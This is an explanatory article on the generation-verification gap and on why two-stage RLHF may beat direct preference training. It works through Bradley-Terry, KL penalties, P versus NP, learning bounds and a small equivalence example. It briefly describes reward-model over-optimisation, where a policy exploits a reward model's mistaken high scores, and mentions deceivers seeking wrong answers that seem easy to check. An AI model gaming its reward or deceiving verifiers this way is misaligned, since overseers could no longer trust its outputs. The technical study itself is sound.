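# The generation-verification gap and its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback

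## Policies, reward models and the two ways to train on preferences

The generation-verification gap is how much harder it is to produce a good answer to a problem than to recognise one. For example, to check a completed Sudoku, a person makes sure that each of the nine rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. To solve it, they have to try digits, work out their consequences and often backtrack. Solving is harder here in that it takes many more computational steps than checking. For other problems, "harder" can mean that a rule for producing good answers takes longer to write down than a rule for recognising them, or that a learner needs more examples to acquire it.

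Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on human judgements, which they collect by asking people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They can adjust the language model directly on these judgements, or they can first train a second model, the reward model, to score answers and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The two-stage method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), tends to give better results. The reason is not obvious, since both methods start from the same judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) attribute the advantage to the generation-verification gap.

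### A language model as a policy

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer ends. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain a higher numerical reward, has a name for a rule of this kind. It is a policy: a map from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Writing π for the policy, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

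π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has probability 0.1. The product of hundreds of such probabilities is tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the first version of the policy. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then continue training it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth imitating. Both steps use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If a coin lands heads seven times in ten, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its chance of heads is 0.7. For a language model, the data are texts, and training raises the sum of the log probabilities of their tokens.

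Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that demonstrations of ideal answers are expensive to collect and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom reduce to one correct text. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This is a gap in human time and effort. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective is also flawed, because maximum likelihood on demonstrations does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and it pushes the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

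### From comparisons to scores

A comparison dataset is a list of prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model gave the rejected answer, "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer, from another model, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

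Nobody in such a dataset has given an answer a score. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

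Fitting a reward model is again maximum likelihood. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice people made. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss. This procedure assumes that everyone's choices are noisy measurements of quality on a single shared scale. Swamy and colleagues concede that this assumption is unreasonable for data pooled from many raters, but like most of the field, they adopt it for most of their analysis.

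### Distance from a reference policy

Both routes also need a measure of how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. For each answer drawn from the new policy, we take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. The divergence is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. If the reference gives two answers 50% each and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.51, so the order matters. Maximum likelihood training also amounts to minimising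 a KL divergence, with the data in the first place and the model in the second.

Developers penalise this distance because a reward model is an approximation, fitted mostly to answers from the reference policy or similar policies, and its scores on very different text are unreliable. A policy that drifts far enough will eventually produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Raising the score past the point where true quality stops improving is called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues add that the penalty also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer.

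### RLHF in two stages

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the full setup. People pick the best of four answers, a reward model learns from their picks, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Later work mostly asks people to choose between two answers.

In the first stage, developers copy the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs one number. The network takes in the prompt and the complete answer, and its output at the final token is the score. Developers train this network on the comparison dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss to produce a reward model.

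The second stage begins with another copy of the fine-tuned model, which serves as the initial policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model, now frozen, scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable, and the cycle repeats with answers from the updated policy. The common choice of algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The quantity it tries to maximise is

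average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Mathematically, the best possible policy for this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. π* is called the soft-optimal policy because it tilts the reference towards high-reward answers without putting all the probability on the best one. If the reference finds two answers equally probable and their rewards are 2 and 1, the soft-optimal policy chooses the better one over the other 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1. Without a reference policy to stay near, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness (entropy), and the formula holds with π_ref uniform. Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because it sums over every answer the model could write. The sampling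 and small updates approach π* without computing Z(x).

### DPO in one stage

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula for π* backwards. If every reward function determines a soft-optimal policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it is soft-optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

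The awkward Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a prediction about human choices that contains no separate reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( β · log [ π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x) ] − β · log [ π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x) ] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to fit the policy to the comparison dataset by maximum likelihood. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of A relative to the reference and halved that of B, the ratios are 2 and 1/2, the difference of their logarithms is log 4, and the predicted chance that people prefer A is 80%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong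 way round. In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and needs neither a separate reward model nor new answers from the policy during training. It still needs a frozen reference policy to compute the probabilities under π_ref. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and the pull towards the reference.

### Two kinds of reward model

The subtitle of the DPO paper describes a language model as "secretly a reward model". The equation for r shows why: any policy's token probabilities can be used to score a finished answer. Swamy and colleagues call such a score a local reward model. The simplest version sums the log probabilities of the tokens, so the earlier two-token answer, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, scores −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. DPO's version subtracts the same sum under the reference policy and multiplies the difference by β. A global reward model, the kind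 RLHF fits in its first stage, has an added output layer that scores the answer as a whole.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call global reward models "explicit" and local ones with a reference "implicit". They stress that developers can build both from the same language model, with the same comparisons and the same loss, and that only the last step, computing the score, differs. That difference matters because a global reward model outputs a number and cannot write text, while a local reward model is also a policy, so raising its score for an answer makes that answer more probable relative to the reference.

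### Offline training, online training and best-of-N

Offline training uses only a fixed set of comparisons. Online training also uses fresh answers from the policy, which a verifier (a reward model, a program or a person) scores during training. Some earlier papers use these terms differently. Stiennon and colleagues call their work "offline" because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, although their policy trained on fresh answers throughout. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, "online" means collecting new human labels during training.

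RLHF is online in its second stage and DPO as first published is offline, but the DPO loss can also be used online. In online DPO, the current policy generates several answers to a prompt, a global reward model ranks them, and the top and bottom answers become a new pair for the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues use this procedure, with 25 answers per prompt, so that their offline and online runs have the same loss and training settings and differ only in the data.

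A reward model can also improve answers without further training. Best-of-N draws N answers from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The selected answers follow a new distribution, and Stiennon and colleagues give its KL divergence from the original policy as log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16, so the divergence grows slowly while the compute grows in proportion to N. Researchers often use best-of-N to test a reward model, because the outcome depends on how well the model ranks answers and not on the details of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

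### Why the detour should not help

DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. But in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), whose web version he was still revising in September 2026, Lambert reports that methods based on reinforcement learning "continue to win out" over simpler alternatives. He counts training against automatic checkers of mathematics and code among these methods, and he admits that the benefit is hard to quantify.

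For checkers of that kind there is no great mystery. A program that runs tests on a fresh answer reports something that was not in the training data. A learned reward model is in a different position, and the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes the difference precise. Let H stand for what people prefer, D for the comparisons collected from them and R for a reward model computed from D. Then

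information in R about H ≤ information in D about H

Because the reward model R is trained on the preference data D, anyone with D could work out whatever R reveals about people's preferences. Fitting R can lose information, since the network reduces thousands of choices to a scoring rule, but it cannot add any. The starting checkpoint doesn't affect this argument if the policy and reward model both start from the same language model, as is standard.

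Fresh answers do not help either, because they add no new human preferences. The policy writes them, and the reward model labels them with its guesses at what people would have said. Swamy and colleagues also note that developers commonly use reward models at least as large as the policy, although an old argument for learning rewards first depends on rewards coming from a much smaller family of functions than policies do.

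The inequality concerns only information and does not determine how many comparisons, or how much computation, each route needs to reach a good policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes reach the same policy under ideal conditions, and they look for the practical difference in the number of comparisons. In the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, they argue that RLHF needs less data because it searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

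## Three senses in which checking can be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues argue that RLHF needs less data, starting from the widely held belief that a computer can check solutions to some problems quickly but cannot find them quickly. They infer that the checker for such a problem has a simpler description than the solver, and then that fewer examples are needed to learn the checker. Checking can be easier in one of these three senses (running time, description and data) but not in another, and each inference needs its own assumption.

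### Less computation

Complexity theory measures how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the length n of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves within n^k + k steps, for some fixed k. One example is deciding whether a number is a perfect square.

A problem belongs to the class NP if a polynomial-time algorithm can check its "yes" answers using a certificate, a string whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Every input with the answer "yes" must have a certificate that the algorithm accepts, and no input with the answer "no" can have one. For example, deciding whether a number is composite is in NP because any divisor other than 1 and the number itself is a certificate, which the algorithm can check by division. NP contains P, since an algorithm that can solve a problem in polynomial time unaided can ignore the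 certificate. Nobody has proved that NP contains any problems outside P, but Cook (2022) reports in *The P versus NP Problem*, the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of the question, that most complexity theorists believe it does.

The logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of the question in a letter dated 20 March 1956 (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). A machine can determine whether a logical formula has a proof of n symbols by trying every string of that length. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps needed must grow with n for the hardest formulas, even on the best possible machine. He could show only that it grows at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from formulating the axioms. Mathematicians could set n so high that if the machine found no proof,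 there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Gödel considered such slow growth entirely possible, but most specialists today disagree.

Von Neumann had cancer and died the next year. The letter came to light only in 1988, according to *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that it can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. By 1988, computer scientists had long since reached the question by another route. In 1971 Cook showed that certain problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP can be translated into any of them in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A year later Richard Karp added 20 more NP-complete problems, and Leonid Levin arrived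 at a similar notion independently.

A graph is a set of points (vertices), some pairs of which are joined by edges. Deciding whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start, is an NP-complete problem. For a graph with 20 vertices, a computer can check a proposed route by confirming that each vertex appears once and that the route's 20 edges are all in the graph. To find a route by brute force, it can fix the starting vertex and try the other 19 in every order. Each cycle turns up twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, candidates. At a billion candidates a second, the search could take almost two years.

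Dynamic programming is much faster. It builds a table with an entry for each set of vertices and each possible last vertex in that set, recording whether some path from the start visits exactly that set and ends at that vertex. The computer fills in each entry by looking at up to 20 entries for sets one vertex smaller. This takes about 2²⁰ × 20 × 20, or 4 × 10⁸, steps, which is less than half a second at the same speed. Most of the apparent gap between checking and producing was therefore due to a poor algorithm. The remaining gap still grows quickly with the number of vertices. At 40 vertices, the checker looks up 40 edges, while dynamic programming takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, or twenty days.

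If P and NP differ, no algorithm can find Hamiltonian cycles in polynomial time on all graphs. This limit concerns the worst graphs and how running time grows as graphs get larger. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a polynomial-time algorithm that works on most inputs. A proof that P = NP would not by itself close the gap, because checking might take n steps and finding n¹⁰⁰.

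More important for language models, the P versus NP question only concerns problems that already have a fast check. Cook concludes that a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would help us design aircraft wings or compose music only to the extent that we can find an efficient algorithm for recognising a good result. We also lack such an algorithm for recognising a good summary. A reward model is an attempt to supply one, and the belief that P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect the attempt to succeed.

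Answering a yes-or-no question is also different from producing a solution. Gödel asked in his letter how hard it is to tell whether a number is prime, and an algorithm now does this in polynomial time. But the algorithm can show that a number is composite without revealing a divisor. Finding one still appears to be hard, and much of internet security relies on that difficulty.

Judging a finished answer also differs from judging an unfinished one. Cook describes how to find values that make a logical formula true, using a procedure that only determines whether such values exist. One sets the first variable to true, checks whether the remaining variables can still make the formula true, switches the first to false if they cannot, and moves on to the next variable. The ability to judge unfinished answers thus reduces production to a short series of checks, but for an NP-complete problem an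 efficient method of judging them is no easier to find than an efficient solver. Because a language model writes one token at a time, it has to make choices like these along the way, but a reward model that scores the complete answer does not.

### A shorter description

If we measure a description by the length of the shortest program, the Hamiltonian cycle problem has almost no gap between producing and checking. Adding a few lines to the checker gives a program that lists every ordering of the vertices, checks each one and prints the first that passes. The same method works for any problem whose answers have a limited length, so the shortest solver is never more than slightly longer than the shortest checker. But the solver may take two years to run, so checking still needs far less computation than producing.

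To get a gap in description, we have to limit how much work a short description can require, as Boolean circuits do. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that has no loops and takes a fixed number of input bits. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. Since each gate operates once per input, size measures both the length of the description and the amount of computation. A neural network that computes a single score is similar, because it runs through a fixed set of operations once.

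Swamy and colleagues use circuit depth to connect NP to simple verifiers. They write that a problem in NP but outside P must have a verifier circuit of polynomial depth and cannot have a generator circuit of polynomial depth. The claim about generators is wrong, because every function from n bits to one bit has a circuit whose depth is only slightly more than n. A brute-force construction has a separate group of gates to recognise each input on which the function should output 1, and joins all the groups with OR gates. If the gates combine signals in pairs, round by round, each group needs about log₂ n rounds of AND gates, and n rounds of OR gates are enough to join the groups, since there are at most 2ⁿ of them.

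A graph with 20 vertices has 190 possible edges, so 190 bits are enough to describe it, and a circuit of depth 199 can compute any function of those bits. A generator can run one such circuit in parallel for each bit of its answer, which adds no depth. However, the circuits may be very large, with as many as 2¹⁹⁰ groups of gates, or about 10⁵⁷.

Circuit size is therefore the right measure for this argument. As Cook notes, every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits. It follows that every problem in NP has small verifier circuits. But a problem outside P can also have small circuits, because a circuit family can use a different design for each input length, even if no program could produce the designs. P ≠ NP therefore does not by itself rule out small generator circuits.

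The argument does work under a stronger assumption, that some problems in NP have no circuits of polynomial size. If such a problem had a small generator, feeding its output into the small verifier would give a small circuit that decides the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Complexity theorists widely believe this assumption too, so the argument still holds, but only for some problems, and only for their worst inputs at sufficiently long lengths. Whether summarising a Reddit post has a smaller verifier than generator is a separate question, which Swamy and colleagues try to answer by experiment.

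### Fewer examples

The step from description to data rests on a standard result in learning theory. Suppose a learner has a finite class H of possible rules, one of which is correct. It sees m random examples with correct labels and picks any rule that fits them all. We want to be confident, with probability at least 1 − δ, that this rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. The following number of examples is enough:

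m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

To see why, we can call a rule bad if it is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. A given bad rule fits each random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. A smaller class needs fewer examples because it contains fewer bad rules that could fit the data by chance.

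With ε and δ both at 5%, a class of 2¹⁰ rules needs 199 examples and a class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules needs 1,447. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b rules, each extra bit of description requires about 14 more examples. This is another reason to measure circuits by size instead of depth, because the number of circuits with a thousand gates is limited, whereas circuits of slightly more than linear depth can compute every possible function. If the labels are noisy, as human preferences are, the required number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, but it still depends on the logarithm of the class size.

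A maze, which Swamy and colleagues also use as an illustration, can have a large gap in data and only a small one in computation. Suppose it has 100 × 100 squares and the learner has a map of the walls but doesn't know where the goal is. A verifier needs a rule of the form "the walk ends at square g and crosses no wall". There are 10,000 candidates for g, so at the same 5% settings the formula gives a sample size of 245 walks, each labelled good or bad. A policy needs a direction for every square, so there are 4^10,000 possible tables of directions. If the learner considers all of them, the formula gives a sample size of about 277,000 squares, each labelled with the correct direction.

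The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, so a large value does not prove that a learner needs that many. But a learner that treats the squares as unrelated has to guess at every square it has not seen, and must see more than nine-tenths of them to reduce its error to 5%. Once the goal is known, however, a computer can fill in the whole table without more examples by working outwards from the goal and visiting each square once.

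A learner that uses the verifier to produce its table can produce only 10,000 different tables, one for each possible goal, and never considers any others. Swamy and colleagues attribute this kind of saving to RLHF.

The saving is less certain for language models than for the maze. The reward model and the policy usually share a network design, so there are roughly as many possible verifiers as possible generators, and the formula gives the same number for both. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that bounds of this type often predict the behaviour of neural networks badly. They must therefore also assume that a network learns a simple function from fewer examples than a complicated one, even when it could represent either.

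One version of the bound in learning theory has this property. If a learner prefers rules with short descriptions, we can replace ln|H| with the description length in bits of the rule the learner picks, multiplied by ln 2. A simple rule then needs few examples, however large the class is. Whether training a language model amounts to preferring short descriptions in this sense is an empirical question that facts about P and NP do not settle.

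### Where checking is no easier

The examples that make checking look easy usually have a solution that can be shown directly. Showing a Hamiltonian cycle proves that a graph has one, but nobody knows a short certificate that works for every graph without one. Similarly, one set of values can prove that a logical formula can be true, but proving that a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true for all values, requires ruling out every exception. Cook explains that if NP differs from the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies.

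Some negative claims are still easy to check because the problem has special structure. For example, a number's complete prime factorisation shows that it has no divisor within a given range. Linear programming, a common method for allocating resources, can produce a certificate that no better solution exists. The blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* points out that a phone can use such a certificate to confirm what a large computer found.

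How easy software is to check depends on what the checker has to establish. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on the role of checking in AI training, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking whether it is secure is harder. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so millions of successful tests do not prove that it has no flaws, though a single failure proves that it has one.

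Some properties have no general check. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Even for such problems, checking can still be easier than producing. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare discovering true statements about a program with checking supplied statements. They prove a form of Rice's theorem for both tasks and make precise the common belief that discovery is harder.

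Halting is also the counterexample in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post on the forum LessWrong that started a long dispute. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no algorithm can verify whether an arbitrary program halts. According to the post, people who think checking is generally easier than producing have drawn their intuitions from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. If so, their intuitions support only the narrower claim that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy.

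Several commenters objected that the example compares two different tasks, writing one program of one's choice and judging every program anyone could write. If someone asks for a program that halts and cannot tell whether the one she receives does, she can ask for a proof or a simpler program. She can insist on a program without loops or recursive calls, which plainly halts. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments, but it is easier to ask for a taller pile.

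Another, more formal reply is that for a fixed yes-or-no question and a free choice of proof system, checking never has to be harder than solving. If a fast algorithm either finds a solution or reports that there is none, a checker can run that algorithm and ignore any certificate it receives. This argument does not cover cases where the producer starts from private information and then discards it. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but a checker given only the product would apparently have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The difficulty disappears if the producer also supplies the two primes.

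Letting the checker reject answers is therefore a good reply to the halting example, but a cautious checker will reject good answers that it cannot follow. It also has to recognize when it cannot follow an answer, as the post's defenders stressed, because someone who wants to deceive it will look for a wrong answer that seems easy to verify. Their critics replied that a second party can point out the flaw, and that confirming a specific flaw is usually easy even in code where finding it was hard. Somebody still has to find the flaw, and another commenter objected that fixing flaws one at a time never establishes that none are left, which is what the person who asked for the code wants to know.

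A later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, applies the disagreement to everyday purchases. Its author suspects that if he thoroughly researched one of his belongings at random, such as a keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it worse than he had noticed. That may well be true, and it would be evidence that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than producing, since few people who overlook a refrigerator's faults could build a better one.

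In RLHF the right to reject is weaker than in these disputes. A standard reward model gives every answer a score, even answers unlike its training data, and has no separate output to mark a score as unreliable. The KL penalty partly compensates by discouraging answers that the reference policy would rarely produce. But it penalizes unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad, and an answer that the reference policy would often produce can still be wrong in a way the reward model misses.

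## Why going through a reward model should make no difference in theory

Swamy and colleagues give a short proof that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and direct training on the comparisons produce the same policy. This conclusion does not match practice, so at least one of the proof's assumptions must fail there, which makes the assumptions more important than the theorem. An artificial language with only eight possible answers is small enough that a reader can check everything by hand.

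### A language with eight answers

Suppose there is one prompt, the vocabulary consists of 0 and 1, and every answer has three tokens. An answer has a reward of ln 4 (about 1.39) if exactly two of its tokens are 1, and 0 otherwise. So 011, 101 and 110 are good answers and the other five are bad. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose a good answer over a bad one with probability sigmoid(ln 4) = 4/5, and choose between two answers of the same kind with equal probability.

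With no reference policy and β = 1, the soft-optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which is 4 for a good answer and 1 for a bad one. The normaliser Z is 3 × 4 + 5 × 1 = 17, so each good answer has probability 4/17 and each bad one 1/17. The total probability of a good answer is 12/17, or about 71%, compared with 37.5% under a policy that chooses each token by a fair coin toss.

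To write these answers token by token, a language model needs a probability for the next token after every possible beginning, or prefix. The four answers that start with 1 have weights 1, 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 10. The first token is therefore 1 with probability 10/17. After a first 0, the answers that continue with 1 have a total weight of 5 and those that continue with 0 have a total weight of 2, so the next token is 1 with probability 5/7. The same sums give the rest of the policy:

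| Text so far | Total weight if the next token is 0 | Total weight if the next token is 1 | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 7 | 10 | 10/17 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1/2 |
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 11 | 4 | 1 | 1/5 |

Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole answer. For 011, this is 7/17 × 5/7 × 4/5 = 4/17. A single counting rule defines the reward, but defining the policy requires a probability at each of seven prefixes.

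### Two projections

Suppose 100 people compare 101 with 100, and 80 of them choose 101. If a reward model puts the two answers a distance d apart, its average loss is

−0.8 · log sigmoid(d) − 0.2 · log(1 − sigmoid(d))

This loss is the entropy of the people's choices, 0.50, plus the KL divergence from the actual 80/20 split to the split the reward model predicts. No reward model can change the entropy. At d = 0 the model predicts an even split, so the loss is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.19. At d = ln 4 it predicts the 80/20 split, so the divergence is zero. Maximum likelihood thus picks the reward model whose predictions are closest to the data. Mathematicians call this a projection, by analogy with finding the point on a surface nearest to a point outside it. It is a forward-KL projection because the data come first in the divergence.

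The second stage of RLHF is also a projection, as Swamy and colleagues show in a lemma. Write P_r for the distribution that gives each answer the probability exp(r)/Z. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives, for any policy π,

KL(π ‖ P_r) = log Z − (average reward under π + entropy of π)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the policy that maximises reward plus entropy is also the one closest to P_r. The policy is now the first argument of the KL divergence, so this is a reverse-KL projection. In the example, log Z is 2.833. The coin-tossing policy has an average reward of 0.520 and an entropy of 2.079, so its divergence from P_r is 0.234. A policy that writes only good answers, each a third of the time, has a reward of 1.386 and an entropy of 1.099, so its divergence is 0.348. At β = 1 it is further from the optimum than coin tossing, because it loses more entropy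 than it gains in reward.

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) call P_r an energy-based model because it defines probabilities by scoring complete answers. They describe the second stage as distilling P_r into an autoregressive model, which chooses one token at a time.

RLHF projects the data onto a set of reward models and then projects the result onto a set of policies. A method like DPO projects the data onto the same set of policies in one step.

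### The equivalence theorem

Let Π be the set of policies that a network can represent, R(Π) the set of their local rewards (the summed log probabilities) and R the set of reward models. Swamy and colleagues prove (Theorem 2.2) that RLHF and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy if R and R(Π) are the same set of functions, there is no reference policy and both methods optimise exactly. The networks may compute these functions differently.

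The proof has three steps. First, both routes begin by minimising the same loss on the same comparisons over the same set of functions, so they find the same function. The direct route uses it as a policy π̂, and RLHF uses it as a reward r̂, with r̂(y) = log π̂(y). Second, the soft-optimal distribution for r̂ is π̂ itself, because exponentiating log π̂(y) gives π̂(y), and these probabilities already add up to 1. Third, RLHF selects the policy in Π closest to this distribution, which is π̂ because π̂ is in Π.

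In the three-token language, both routes fit comparisons in which good answers beat bad ones 80% of the time. The direct route gives a policy with probability 4/17 for each good answer and 1/17 for each bad one. RLHF first fits a reward of ln(4/17), or −1.45, for good answers and ln(1/17), or −2.83, for bad ones. The difference is ln 4, which corresponds to the 80% win rate, and the soft-optimal policy for this reward is the same as the direct route's policy.

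The proof doesn't require people to follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the dataset to be large or representative. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. If the comparisons are misleading, training with or without a reward model produces the same bad policy.

### What has to hold

Exact optimisation is a strong assumption because it requires an optimum to exist. If everyone who compared 101 with 100 chose 101, a model could always fit the data slightly better by moving the two scores further apart. Many datasets record only one choice for each pair, so a sufficiently flexible network can keep widening the differences indefinitely. The final differences depend on when training stops, which the theorem does not cover.

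There may also be several optima. If nobody compared 111 with any other answer, the data would not constrain its reward. Setting the reward to 0 gives a policy that writes 111 about 6% of the time, and setting it to ln 100 gives one that writes it 86% of the time. Both fit the comparisons equally well. The proof in the 2025 version assumes for simplicity that the optimum is unique, while the version submitted to ICLR states the theorem for sets of optima. Swamy and colleagues say that, in that form, the two routes share the same optima whatever answers the dataset covers. But a training run produces only one policy, so the two routes can still lead to different optima.

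Read literally, the assumption about matching sets excludes even the reward in the example, because the exponentials of a local reward must add up to 1 and those of the counting rule add up to 17. Subtracting ln 17 from every reward fixes this without changing the predicted choices or the soft-optimal policy. The two routes must also use the same β. If the direct route used β = 1 and the second stage of RLHF used β = 0.5, the weight of a good answer would rise from 4 to 16, and the RLHF policy would write good answers 91% of the time instead of 71%.

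A real mismatch between the set of policies and the set of reward models changes the result. Suppose the policy can't use the previous tokens and must write a 1 with the same probability p at every position, while the reward model can still represent the counting rule. If people compare every pair of answers equally often, direct maximum likelihood gives p = 0.577. RLHF first learns the correct reward and then finds the best such policy for it, which has p = 0.561. The difference is small here but need not be in general, and later work has studied what happens when the policy set is richer than the reward model set, or the reverse.

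Swamy and colleagues think their experiments, in which both models share a network design, come fairly close to matching sets. But models with similar architectures can't necessarily represent the same functions. In the three-token language, a global reward model only has to count the 1s at the end of the answer, while a local reward model has to produce seven correct probabilities whose products agree with the count. Whether a network of a given size can do both depends on the task.

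The sets do match if both models are unrestricted tables with a separate entry for every case. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove that a policy's log probabilities, relative to a reference policy's, can reproduce the preferences implied by any reward function, including one that assigns rewards token by token. Blondel and colleagues prove a similar result for learning from demonstrations. With unrestricted functions, the best model that scores whole answers fits exactly as well as the best model that predicts the next token.

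### With a reference policy

Standard RLHF uses a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus in Theorem 2.2. With this penalty, RLHF gives the same policy as DPO under the assumptions of Theorem 2.3. These are exact optimisation and matching sets, as before, plus a realisability condition. Π must contain both the policy that maximises likelihood among all conceivable policies and the one that minimises the DPO loss among them.

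The proof follows the earlier one, with an extra factor of π_ref. DPO scores an answer by log π − log π_ref. This difference matches the fitted reward r̂ only if π is proportional to π_ref exp(r̂), which is also the form of the soft-optimal policy under a KL penalty.

Suppose the reference policy in the three-token language writes a 1 with probability 1/3 at each position. It then produces a good answer 22% of the time. If we multiply its probability for each good answer by 4, leave the others unchanged, and normalise, we get a policy that produces a good answer 53% of the time. Both RLHF and DPO should find this policy, which writes a 1 in the first position with probability 21/45, or 47%.

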